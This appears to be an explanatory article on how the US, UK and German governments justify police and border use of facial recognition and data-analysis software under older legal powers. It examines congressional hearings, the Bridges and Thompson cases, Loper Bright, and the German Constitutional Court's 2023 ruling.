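# How governments use AI under laws written for older technologies

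## Where a public body's power to use a tool comes from

A public body generally needs a statute, common-law rule, court order or delegated power that permits what it does. When police forces, border agencies and welfare offices began to use artificial intelligence (AI), such as face-matching software, legislatures had often passed no law about such systems. Officials relied instead on powers that predated the systems or their use. Courts have accepted some of these arrangements and rejected others, depending largely on what the older power was and how far the new system goes beyond it.

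On 4 June 2019 the US House Committee on Oversight and Reform asked two agencies about their power to use facial recognition. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was using it in criminal investigations, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, was testing it at airports. The hearing transcript, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), contains their answers.

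Kimberly Del Greco, for the FBI, described how the bureau used driver's licence photos from 21 states. An FBI unit sends a state a picture of an unknown person, and the state runs the search and returns a list of candidates. She cited state laws and a federal act on the privacy of driver records as authority for the searches. The chairman, Elijah Cummings, asked whether those state laws had anticipated facial recognition. Del Greco said the states had passed them because of licence fraud, before the FBI's programme began. "We are just leveraging that state law," she told him. Illinois was the only state where an elected official had signed the agreement with the FBI.

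At a hearing on federal facial recognition programs, Austin Gould of the TSA cited the Aviation and Transportation Security Act of 2001 as the authority for the agency's airport trials. He said the act charges the TSA with positively identifying people who board aircraft. Mark Meadows, a Republican who sat on the House transportation committee, had the statute in front of him and disagreed, saying "we never envisioned any of this". Neither he nor Gould knew of any appropriation for the trials, and Meadows advised the TSA to stop until it had found its authority. FCW's *Are federal facial recognition programs supported by existing law?*, a trade-press account of the hearing, notes that both parties complained about decades-old laws.

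### Five sources of authority

The agencies at the hearing relied on statutes, but a public body may also have common-law powers, which judges have recognised over time and no statute grants. A British constable who stands in a shopping street and watches the crowd for a wanted man is using such a power. British police have also relied on it for live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. Common-law powers are broad, and their limits are hard to determine because nobody has written them down in one place.

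A specific statute assigns a particular job to a named body, as the 2001 act does for the TSA. A delegated administrative power lets an agency fill in part of the law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts gives the example of a wage law that exempts certain paid companions of elderly or infirm people and leaves the Secretary of Labor to define the terms.

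Agencies also have powers to buy goods and services. Gould testified that the TSA may make agreements under which airports and airlines procure cameras on its behalf.

A court order is usually much narrower. In 2019, police in Virginia who were looking for a credit union robber asked a magistrate for a "geofence" warrant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the warrant required Google to hand over location data for phones within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. The data had no names at first. Officers then narrowed the list, obtained two hours of movements for the remaining phones, and finally obtained the identities of three users.

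### Buying, holding and acting

An agency with the authority to buy a tool may still lack the authority to hold the data the tool needs or to act on the result. Airlines could procure the TSA's cameras, for example, but the matching software and the database belonged to the government, and Gould had to defend those separately. Katie Hill, a Democratic member, asked what would stop an airline from keeping or selling the pictures. She quoted a press report in which Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency whose system the TSA used, said it could not control what the companies did with them. Holding such data also creates a security risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a breach in a CBP trial in 2019 exposed about 184,000 images of travellers.

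An agency can use data it does not hold, as the FBI did with face photos. Its own collection contained about 36 million mug shots. Gretta Goodwin of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, put the number of photos in all the collections open to FBI searches at about 640 million, most of them from passports and driving licences. Del Greco objected to the word "access" because the states ran the searches and the FBI purged the photos they sent back. That is a fair objection about who held the photos, but it does little for drivers whose faces the states compared with a suspect's.

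Holding data also brings duties under older laws, and an agency that takes its power from an old statute can hardly treat those duties as out of date. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment, and the Privacy Act requires a public notice describing a system of records. GAO reported in 2016 that the FBI had published neither on time for its face searches. The Justice Department disputed GAO's reading of the law. By the hearing, five of GAO's six recommendations on privacy and accuracy were still open.

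Del Greco said repeatedly that the FBI's system produces leads, not identifications. It returns between two and 50 candidates, and a trained examiner reviews them. She agreed that a lead could end in a conviction, but said she did not believe that telling criminal defendants about the search was part of the process. A defendant who never learns that software picked out his face cannot ask a court whether the search was lawful.

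### From an old power to a new tool

Legislatures have a good reason to write laws that name a task and leave the technology open, because definitions of a technology become outdated. The Congressional Research Service warns that a narrow definition of facial recognition may miss later developments, while a broad ban may also cover people unlocking their own phones. Two bills in the 2025–26 Congress differ in scope. One covers systems that identify a person from an image or video frame, and the other also covers systems that infer emotion, associations or location. A law that tells an agency to identify passengers, without saying how, avoids the problem and can last for decades.

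The drawback is that a public body can start using a tool without anyone having debated it. Some states have written specific rules instead. Colorado and Washington require a warrant or court order for certain uses of facial recognition, such as continuous surveillance or real-time identification.

When the law neither clearly allows nor forbids a tool, officials reason that the agency needs no new permission because the law already gives it the task, staff have long done that task by hand, and the software only does it faster. Del Greco told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that police had performed photo line-ups "for decades" and that automation had made such searches more efficient. When Stephen Lynch, a Democratic member, remarked that the TSA had been checking identities for a long time, Gould agreed that it had done so "manually."

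This argument is quite convincing for some uses. Gould said that for most domestic travellers the TSA planned to use one-to-one matching, in which a machine compares the passenger's face with the photo on their identity card and no image leaves the checkpoint. An officer checking a licence by hand makes the same comparison, and passengers could ask for that manual check instead.

The comparison with a line-up is much less convincing for the licence searches. A line-up shows a witness a handful of faces, normally with a suspect already among them. A database search can begin without a suspect and cover millions of people with no connection to the crime. No police force could have done that by hand, so calling the software a faster line-up leaves out most of what it adds. The number of searches also matters. The FBI's mug-shot system alone handled 152,500 between fiscal year 2017 and April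 2019.

Clay Higgins, a Republican member and former police officer, defended the comparison with older tools. He said that police already use licence plate readers across the country, and that cameras do not make arrests because an investigator still has to establish probable cause. That requirement is a safeguard against wrongful arrest, but it does not settle whether the police may search everyone's photo. The FBI did not extend the reasoning to real-time face recognition. When Justin Amash asked whether the Justice Department believed the bureau had statutory authority for it, Del Greco replied, "Not to my knowledge."

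### The tests courts apply

A court will usually begin with the statute and ask whether what the public body did falls within its words and purpose. Meadows's objection that Congress never envisioned face scans would probably not be enough for an American judge. In *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), the Supreme Court applied a disability law to state prisons and reasoned that a statute's reach into situations its drafters did not foresee shows that it is broad, not ambiguous. A better objection is that the agency is doing something other than the task the statute describes. One could argue that a duty to identify people boarding aircraft does not cover photographing them when they drop off their bags, which the TSA was also trying in Atlanta.

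Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an interference with private life must also be "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights reads this phrase as a quality-of-law test, which requires the law to be accessible, foreseeable in its effects and protective against arbitrary use. Britain lost on this point in *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), after police tapped an antique dealer's telephone on a minister's warrant. An English judge had found nothing unlawful in the tapping because no law forbade it, but the European Court held that English law did not make clear enough how much discretion officials had. A practice can therefore be lawful under domestic law and still violate Article 8 because the law behind it is too vague.

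Under purpose limitation, a principle of European data protection law, an agency that collected data for one purpose needs a separate justification to use it for another. The licence photos are a clear example, since states collected them to license drivers and the FBI used them to look for suspects. In the United States, the federal driver-records act of 1994 provides a justification of sorts by letting states disclose photos to law enforcement for its official functions, but Congress wrote that exception long before police could search a whole state's drivers by face.

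American courts also ask whether the government has carried out a "search". The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the usual test is whether officials intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. If they did not, the amendment does not apply, and only statutes and internal policy restrain the agency. The answer can be hard to predict, as the Virginia robbery case shows. The trial judge found that the geofence warrant violated the amendment but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith. A panel of the appeals court found that no search had taken place, and the full appeals court then divided evenly. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the officers had conducted a search when they acquired the location data. Such a request now generally requires a warrant (Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under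 Fourth Amendment protection*). The ruling narrows the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company.

### Who decides what an old statute means

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reading of its statute if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was permissible, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* forty years later in *Loper Bright*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves.

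An agency's view can still persuade judges, especially if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. This puts an agency that finds a new use for an old law at a disadvantage, because its reading will often be neither early nor settled, but the agency can still win. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Supreme Court, describes three later cases in which the justices interpreted the statute themselves, then treated the agency's long-held view as confirmation. In one of them, they let the federal firearms agency regulate kits of weapon parts under a 1968 act.

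Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies discretion. When a statute uses a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", the best reading may be that Congress left the choice to the agency. The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. Earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law.

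The effect so far looks moderate. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, an analysis for an advocacy group, counted 91 cases from the first 14 months. Courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57 percent, against more than 70 percent in studies of the *Chevron* years. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute's words unambiguous. These disputes were over formal rules, and an agency may start using software without ever issuing a rule, so the figures are at best a rough guide to how a case about software would go.

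*Loper Bright* also has no effect until somebody sues. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024) points out that the decision directs courts and does not legally bind agencies or Congress. An official can still read an old statute broadly, and that reading stands in practice until a court or the legislature rejects it. The TSA kept using face matching after Meadows's advice and has expanded its trials since 2021. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still setting out options for how Congress might define the technology.

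When a public body uses a new system under an older legal authority, there are five things to find out: what the authority actually permitted, how officials read it, how the system expanded what staff could do, who objected, and what followed in the courts and the legislature.

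## Britain: live facial recognition under common-law police powers

Police in England and Wales scan faces in the street although Parliament has never passed a law about the practice. Essex Police acknowledge in their *LFR Legal Mandate* (2026) that live facial recognition "is not subject to dedicated primary legislation". Forces rely instead on their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, which two major court rulings have left in place. South Wales Police lost the first case, in 2020, because their rules gave individual officers too much discretion. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, won the second in 2026 with more detailed rules.

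### How a scan works

Officers begin with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. Software converts each face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. A camera, often on a van, then films a marked area of the street, and the software makes a template of every face it detects. Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), acknowledges that its own vans capture everyone who walks through the zone.

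The software compares each new template with those on the watchlist and scores their similarity. Two pictures of the same person rarely match exactly, because lighting, angle and age change how a face looks. Operators therefore set a similarity threshold, and any score above it produces an alert. Lowering the threshold finds more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers. A longer watchlist also makes false alerts more likely, because it contains more faces that a passer-by might resemble.

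The software processes the face of everyone who walks past. After an alert, an officer looks at the pictures and decides whether to approach the person. If there is no match, the Metropolitan Police's system deletes the biometric data immediately, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of the London case. It also blurs the faces of unmatched people, and a trained operator monitors the live feed.

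Police also use facial recognition after a crime. According to the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), they run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database. Police run these searches to identify someone in a picture they already have, while live facial recognition scans whoever happens to be in the street. Both major court cases concerned the live form.

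### Why police relied on the common law

Police constables have a common-law duty to prevent and detect crime. Well before facial recognition, judges had accepted that this duty gives them the power to collect and keep information for policing, including photographs taken in public. Police need a statute when they do something that would otherwise be a legal wrong, such as entering a house or taking someone's fingerprints by force. Looking at a face in the street is not a legal wrong, so on this view police needed no new statute to use the software.

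Parliament regulates biometrics more strictly when police have to touch people to collect them. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets out when police may take, keep and use fingerprints and DNA. The Home Office concedes that the rules on facial images leave more room for discretion and have no specific statutory oversight. A camera can collect face data from thousands of people in a day under these looser rules.

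Comparing the cameras to a constable watching a crowd is fair in terms of purpose, but it leaves out the scale, as does the FBI's comparison with a photo line-up.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first legal challenge. South Wales Police had used the cameras on a shopping street in the city in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, and he said they had scanned his face both times. The High Court ruled against him in September 2019, holding that common-law powers were enough for the police to use the system. The cameras involved no force, physical contact or entry onto private property, so the judges saw no need for a statutory power like those that authorise physical searches.

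Bridges appealed, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found in his favour on three of his five grounds. The court left in place the finding about the common-law power, as Immigration Enforcement points out in its *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026). But the police still had to meet the quality-of-law test under Article 8, because scanning interferes with private life even when the software deletes the data immediately.

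They failed it because their documents in practice left individual officers to decide who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. Besides suspects and missing people, the force could list anyone it wanted intelligence about, which might describe almost anybody. The documents also set no real limits on where the cameras could be used.

The other two findings concerned general statutes that apply to public bodies whatever technology they use. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. South Wales Police had written one, but had wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8, and so had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held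 that the force had breached this duty by never satisfying itself, directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer's secrecy about its training data did not excuse this failure.

The police kept the common-law power, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the two deployments were proportionate because their effect on Bridges was slight. It also rejected a complaint about the force's policy document on sensitive data. Most usefully for other forces, it accepted that general law combined with published guidance could satisfy Article 8. A force could therefore fix the main defect by writing a better policy, without waiting for new legislation.

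### Thompson and Carlo

On 23 February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to provide fingerprints. The brother was then on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson, according to an article by the legal academic William Page for Inforrm, a media-law blog. Software can easily confuse brothers, and the officers' own check did not prevent the stop.

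Thompson went to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who said that the cameras could deter people from attending protests. They challenged a policy that the force adopted on 11 September 2024, more than six months after the stop, so the court was not deciding whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully.

The claimants did not dispute that the police had the power to use the technology. They argued that the policy breached Article 8, as well as Articles 10 and 11, which protect expression and assembly, because it left officers too much choice about where, why and against whom to use the technology. The power came from the common law, but nearly all the detail on how to use it came from the policy, which the police had written themselves. The case therefore depended on whether the policy was clear enough to count as "law" in the Convention's sense.

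The policy permits live facial recognition in three situations:

- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots;
- in protective security operations, such as those for major events or critical national infrastructure;
- where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place.

The claimants focused on crime hotspots. To identify hotspots, police lay a grid of hexagons over London and score each one on three years of crime data, as Inforrm explains. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local command unit's area. Officers also draw on "operational experience". The watchlist for a hotspot may contain five categories of people, which the policy defines by type of offence or court order.

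On 21 April 2026 Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim. They held that a policy may leave officers some discretion as long as its rules prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants said "operational experience" was too vague, but the judges read it as the force's collective knowledge, not an individual officer's hunch. They also rejected the argument that police could choose places just because they were crowded, since the number of passers-by is not a criterion for deployment. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, taking into account the risk of deterring lawful protest. The judges said people could foresee the consequences of entering a deployment area "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", as quoted in Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*.

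The ruling is persuasive on the question the claimants asked, since this policy is far more specific than the one in *Bridges*. But a specific policy can still permit wide use. The grid ranks hexagons against others in the same territory, so roughly a quarter of them should qualify even where crime is low. The court excluded the claimants' expert reports on how much of London the policy covered, because they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful.

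It is also debatable how firmly such a policy binds the police. English courts will usually hold a public body to a policy it has published, but a police force can amend its own policy without asking Parliament, and other forces can write different ones.

The judges also rejected the argument that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*, holding that its place on the spectrum of police powers had not fundamentally changed. That seems right for one person walking past one camera, because the software still makes a template, finds no match and deletes it. It is less convincing for someone who passes such cameras regularly. The Metropolitan Police had by then piloted static cameras in Croydon, south London, but the court declined to consider how far the policy could apply to permanent systems, calling the question speculation.

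William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies and is more concerned. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he calls facial recognition intrusive and says it conflicts directly with fundamental rights. He expects it to become part of existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. Webster was responding to the government's plans, not the judgment, but the spread he expects is the best reason to doubt that little has changed since *Bridges*.

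Writing on Inforrm, Page mainly criticises how narrowly the claimants framed their case. The court did not have to decide whether the force's use of the technology was necessary. The claimants barely pressed the concern that police would deploy it disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, and they brought no claim under the equality duty, although such a claim had succeeded in *Bridges*. They also had evidence that police might have used one watchlist for two different places, but this concerned how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

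### Deployments and arrests

Ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025. In July 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee that around 18 of the 43 forces were using it in some form, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The government has spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

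The Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests as a direct result of live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter related to violence against women and girls. The static cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The force reported that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent.

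The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find people police are looking for. They do not show how many arrests led to a conviction, or how many of those people police would have found without the cameras. The Home Office's announcement also omits how many faces the Croydon cameras scanned and how many alerts were false, so readers cannot use it to weigh the arrests against the intrusion.

The fall in crime is weaker evidence because, without a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of it was due to the cameras rather than a wider trend or the officers who worked alongside them. If police chose the site because its crime was unusually high, crime would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

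A correct match may also involve someone who has not committed a new crime. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching civil orders or notification requirements. The other 79 stops led to no such arrests, though police may have good reasons to check on registered sex offenders at a crowded event.

### The government's plan for a statute

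The government says police already have a legal basis for live facial recognition but need a better one. In its December 2025 consultation, the Home Office described this basis as common-law powers plus a "patchwork" of equality, human rights and data protection law. A Croydon resident who wanted to understand the cameras on the high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's own papers. The Home Office also concluded that the existing framework did not give police enough confidence to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", so the planned law is meant to support expansion as well as restrain it.

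The consultation closed on 12 February 2026, and in the King's Speech in May the government announced that it intended to legislate. At the July hearing Lord Foster of Bath, who chairs the Lords' Justice and Home Affairs Committee, asked why the legislation was taking so long and why the government had let police move from mobile to fixed cameras "without having a proper legal underpinning". Mahmood replied that one existed, but that consistent use across all 43 forces needed a "robust legal framework".

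The government published its response on 4 November 2026. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations, and a single independent oversight body. In extreme cases, this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested systems and meet standards set by a statutory code of practice. A separate code would cover businesses such as shops.

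The new law would also require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers deploy the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. The effect would depend on the drafting. With a long enough watchlist, police could meet that test in almost any busy part of London. If the law required intelligence about particular people, it could rule out many of the hotspot deployments that the High Court upheld.

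The framework will extend to public bodies outside law enforcement, which the consultation had not proposed. This could matter for local councils. Liberty Investigates reported in *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) that North Tyneside and Preston each operate more than 100 facial recognition cameras. Preston uses them partly against anti-social behaviour. Councils do not have a constable's common-law powers, so *Bridges* gives them little authority to use the technology.

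Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November but said they lacked detail in important areas. He wants to know which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have adequate resources. He has also seen differences in practice between forces. The government intends to make the changes through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament when he wrote. Until Parliament passes such a bill, police will continue to rely on the common law and their own policies.

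Scotland's government, by contrast, intends to ensure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before deployments start, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

### From policing to immigration enforcement

While preparing the new law, the Home Office also began using live facial recognition itself. In November 2025 it announced a three-day trial at Holyhead, the main port for ferries from the Republic of Ireland. The aim was to pick out people returning in breach of deportation orders, as PublicTechnology reported in *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025).

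Immigration Enforcement set out its authority in the legal mandate of February 2026. It relies first on implied powers in the Immigration Act 1971. The Act makes it a crime to enter the country in breach of a deportation order, and the unit infers a power to identify people who do so. It cites a 2013 Supreme Court decision, which it reads as confirming that the Act carries "ancillary and incidental powers" to run immigration control. If that argument fails, it would rely on a common-law power, for which it cites the 2019 ruling in *Bridges*. For the watchlist, regulations from 2021 expressly allow it to use photographs of deportees and others for immigration and law enforcement purposes.

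The argument for the watchlist is the strongest of these because it is based on written rules about biometric data. The common-law argument is weaker because *Bridges* concerned police officers and their duty to prevent and detect crime, and immigration officers are not constables. Immigration Enforcement reduces this problem by working with a police force that supplies staff and equipment, and in February it described the deployments as mainly a search for suspected criminals. It would use a match for general immigration purposes only in exceptional cases.

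An updated policy of 8 October 2026 covers administrative immigration functions as well as criminal cases, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The Home Office defends this use on the grounds that the technology supports powers its officers already have. The policy requires a specific justification for each use, restricts who can go on a watchlist, and bars officers from taking enforcement action on an automated alert alone.

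The change makes the Home Office rely more on the implied powers in the 1971 Act, because the common-law fallback, a power to detect crime, is of little use for finding people whose suspected breach is administrative rather than criminal. The Home Office can still argue that finding these people is incidental to running immigration control. But the February mandate derived its power to identify people mainly from criminal offences, so its reasoning needs a further step to cover administrative cases.

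Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch considers identifying people over administrative breaches fundamentally different from looking for criminal suspects. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, is more concerned about the records behind the watchlists. She points to earlier errors in the Home Office's electronic visa system and warns that mistakes in the same databases could lead officers to stop the wrong people. The officer's check offers little protection against such an error, because the face would match correctly and only the immigration record would be wrong.

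In November 2026 the Home Office was considering live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). In its February mandate, Immigration Enforcement had called the intrusion relatively low, partly because the cameras would be in places that already had CCTV, where people expect less privacy. It also said it had evidence that people were returning through the ports it chose. Railway stations have plenty of CCTV too, but the Home Office would need new evidence that the people it is looking for are likely to be there.

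## Germany: police data analysis using records collected for other purposes

German police forces have bought software that analyses records they already hold, including crime reports, witnesses' details and data from phones. Officers had collected these records under ordinary police powers, usually for a single case. Hesse began to analyse them together before any statute mentioned the practice, and Bavaria tested similar software on real people's records without a specific law. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis can interfere with people's rights in ways that the original collection did not, and that it then needs its own justification.

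### How the platforms work

Police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria use versions of Gotham, a program from the US company Palantir, under the names hessenDATA, DAR and VeRA respectively. Police forces tend to keep their records in separate systems, each with its own users and access rules. Gotham brings these records together so that an investigator can search them all at once and see connections between people, objects and events.

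The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the judgment on the Hesse and Hamburg laws, lists the data available through the hessenDATA platform. The platform automatically drew on three databases: one for criminal investigations, one for information that might help future investigations, and a case management system covering all police proceedings. Investigators could also analyse internal police messages, the contents of seized phones and communications traffic data, which shows who contacted whom and when. Some of the traffic data came from radio cell queries, in which police obtain data on the phones that used a particular mast, with each query producing around 100,000 pieces of data. The platform had no direct connection to the internet or to other states' systems, but police could add outside material in individual cases.

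By the time of the court's hearing in December 2022, hessenDATA was accessible to 2,099 people, who used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 2,000 of these, police were trying to avert a danger. The other 12,000 were precautionary, meaning police wanted to prevent certain serious crimes but did not need to show a specific danger.

Bavaria's platform similarly combines case records, a police search database and official correspondence with selected data from the operations control system and a program for traffic offences, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*.

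### From an accident report to a criminal investigation

Suppose a woman in Hesse sees two cars collide and gives an officer her name and address. The officer needs these details to find out who caused the accident, and includes them in a report in the case management system. The system automatically passes new entries to hessenDATA.

Months later, an investigator looking into a burglary gang searches for one of the drivers. The platform can link the driver to the accident, and the accident to the witness. A competent investigator would probably see that the witness has nothing to do with the gang. But if her name also appears in a report from a street where the gang was active, the investigator may start to take an interest in her. She would probably not find out about the search, so she could hardly challenge it in court.

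Purpose limitation, the rule that a new use of data needs a separate justification, should protect people whose records the police reuse. Under German constitutional law, a police authority may use data it collected as a lead if it is performing the same task and protecting the same legal interests. It may use the data for a new purpose only if it would be allowed to collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. The data must also provide a specific basis for further investigation. Much stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and remote searches of computers.

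A witness's address is not very sensitive, so most of her protection comes from the requirement of a specific basis. The judges asked Hesse's interior ministry how it ensured that entries in the case management system met this requirement. The ministry replied that one could never rule out that an entry might help prevent a crime. It added that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had documented something about them. By that reasoning, almost any record would qualify, including one about a witness to a collision.

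Police also need to know why each record was collected before they can apply purpose limitation. Both states required police to label data, with wide exemptions, but everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not doing so. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that the state's law on data analysis might be exempt from purpose limitation altogether. The court found this reading reasonable because it is hard to check the purpose of each record in software designed to merge them.

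### Software before statute

Hesse was the first German state to acquire Gotham (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). When it bought the program in 2017, the police had only general rules on the use of stored data. In 2018 the state parliament created a specific power in section 25a of the police act. The court described the new section as a framework for police activities that were "already established in practice". Hesse deserves some credit for passing this law within about a year and without a court order, but the law set almost no limits on what the police could do with the software.

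Hamburg modelled its law of December 2019 on Hesse's and had not yet used the power when the court ruled.

North Rhine-Westphalia added a specific power to section 23 of its police act. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF, 2022), a civil rights group that brings test cases, challenged the power in October 2022, describing it as a new legal basis for merging and analysing data. Police may have analysed data this way before the power was added, but the fact that it was new does not prove they did, so the order of events is less certain than in Hesse or Bavaria.

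Bavaria negotiated a framework contract with Palantir in March 2022. On the day of the 2023 judgment, its interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would seek a legal basis for VeRA in the state's police act, euro security (2023) reported. The tests began the following month, before such a law existed. The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk made them public on 30 November 2023, according to an opposition member's question published by the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament.

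The government confirmed that the tests used real data. Its answer, also published by the Bayerischer Landtag, relied on general provisions of the state's data protection act. The government argued that only the project team had access to the data and that the team was checking whether the system worked and was secure. It said the police act did not need to authorise the tests because nobody used the data for police purposes.

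The distinction between a test and an investigation is reasonable, because a technical check does not put anyone at risk of a police visit, but it has limits. A month before the tests began, the court had held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it processes, whether or not it produces a lead. The government's answer would also be more convincing if it had explained why the tests could not use invented records.

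Critics quoted in heise online's *Police Data Analysis* say that the data came from people in Bavaria and other states, and that Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, learned of the tests only from the press. The ministry says he was informed. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte says in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that Bavaria used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis. The state later added Article 61a to its police act and ran a pilot from September to December 2024.

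Petri has also objected to how the police now use VeRA. Officers often use it for property crime, and he warns that routine use would put many innocent people at risk of police action. The interior ministry replies, in heise online's *Palantir*, that the law covers property crime and that only specially trained investigators use the software.

### Why analysis needs its own justification

The German constitution protects a right to informational self-determination, which broadly means a person's control over data about them. The court accepted that police routinely combine information from different sources and that overcoming the limits of manual work is a legitimate aim. But it objected that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reviewing and linking of data, which restricted how much they could process. Software removes that limit and can produce profiles of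 a person's movements, behaviour and relationships that no officer could have compiled by hand, so purpose limitation alone may offer too little protection.

How serious the interference is depends mainly on which data and methods the law allows. A legislature can reduce it by excluding biometric data and data about people who are not under suspicion, setting short retention periods, or requiring officers to add files by hand for each search. Looking up a name and returning the matches is a fairly mild interference. It is more serious when the software searches for statistical patterns without starting from a suspect, and particularly serious when it rates how dangerous a person is.

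The court then matched the conditions for using the software to the seriousness of the interference. If the interference is serious, the police may use the software only when there is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as a person's life or the security of the state. Specific facts must indicate what kind of incident might happen in the foreseeable future and who might be involved. For a less serious interference, the law may require only one of the two, an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest. If the analysis reveals only what officers could realistically have found more slowly without it, purpose limitation may be enough.

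In that last situation, the court accepts much the same argument the FBI made when it compared face searches with photo line-ups. But the statute itself has to keep the software within those limits, because a promise from the police is not enough.

The court also considered self-learning systems, which it equates with AI. These can refine the profiles that police use or create new ones, and even experts may find it hard to check how they reached a result. The court was also concerned about discrimination, and about outsiders gaining access to data through software from private companies or foreign states. Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. The court did not say which safeguards would be sufficient, because the complainants had not properly raised that point. A statute that allows analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude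 such systems.

### What the court struck down

The Hesse and Hamburg laws let police analyse stored data in "justified individual cases", as a precaution against serious crimes or to avert a danger. Neither law limited the methods of analysis or specified which datasets the police could use. In the court's view, the laws allowed police to create "comprehensive profiles of persons, groups and circles with a single click".

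Hesse replied that its police were more careful than the law required, and ran precautionary analyses only if they suspected that a serious crime had already happened and expected similar ones to follow. The judges thought this approach could be a starting point for a better law, but found that the existing statute did not require it. It also emerged at the hearing that for some types of crime the police assumed in every case that more would follow.

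Hamburg had tried to rule out self-learning software by calling the process "data interpretation" rather than "data analysis", but the court saw no significant difference between the terms. It also gave no weight to the argument that current technology could not do everything the laws allowed, because it assesses a power by everything the law permits, including uses that only later technology will make possible. The High Court in London took a narrower approach when it declined to consider permanent face-scanning cameras. The German approach seems better for a law about software, since a supplier can add a capability in an update without a new vote in parliament.

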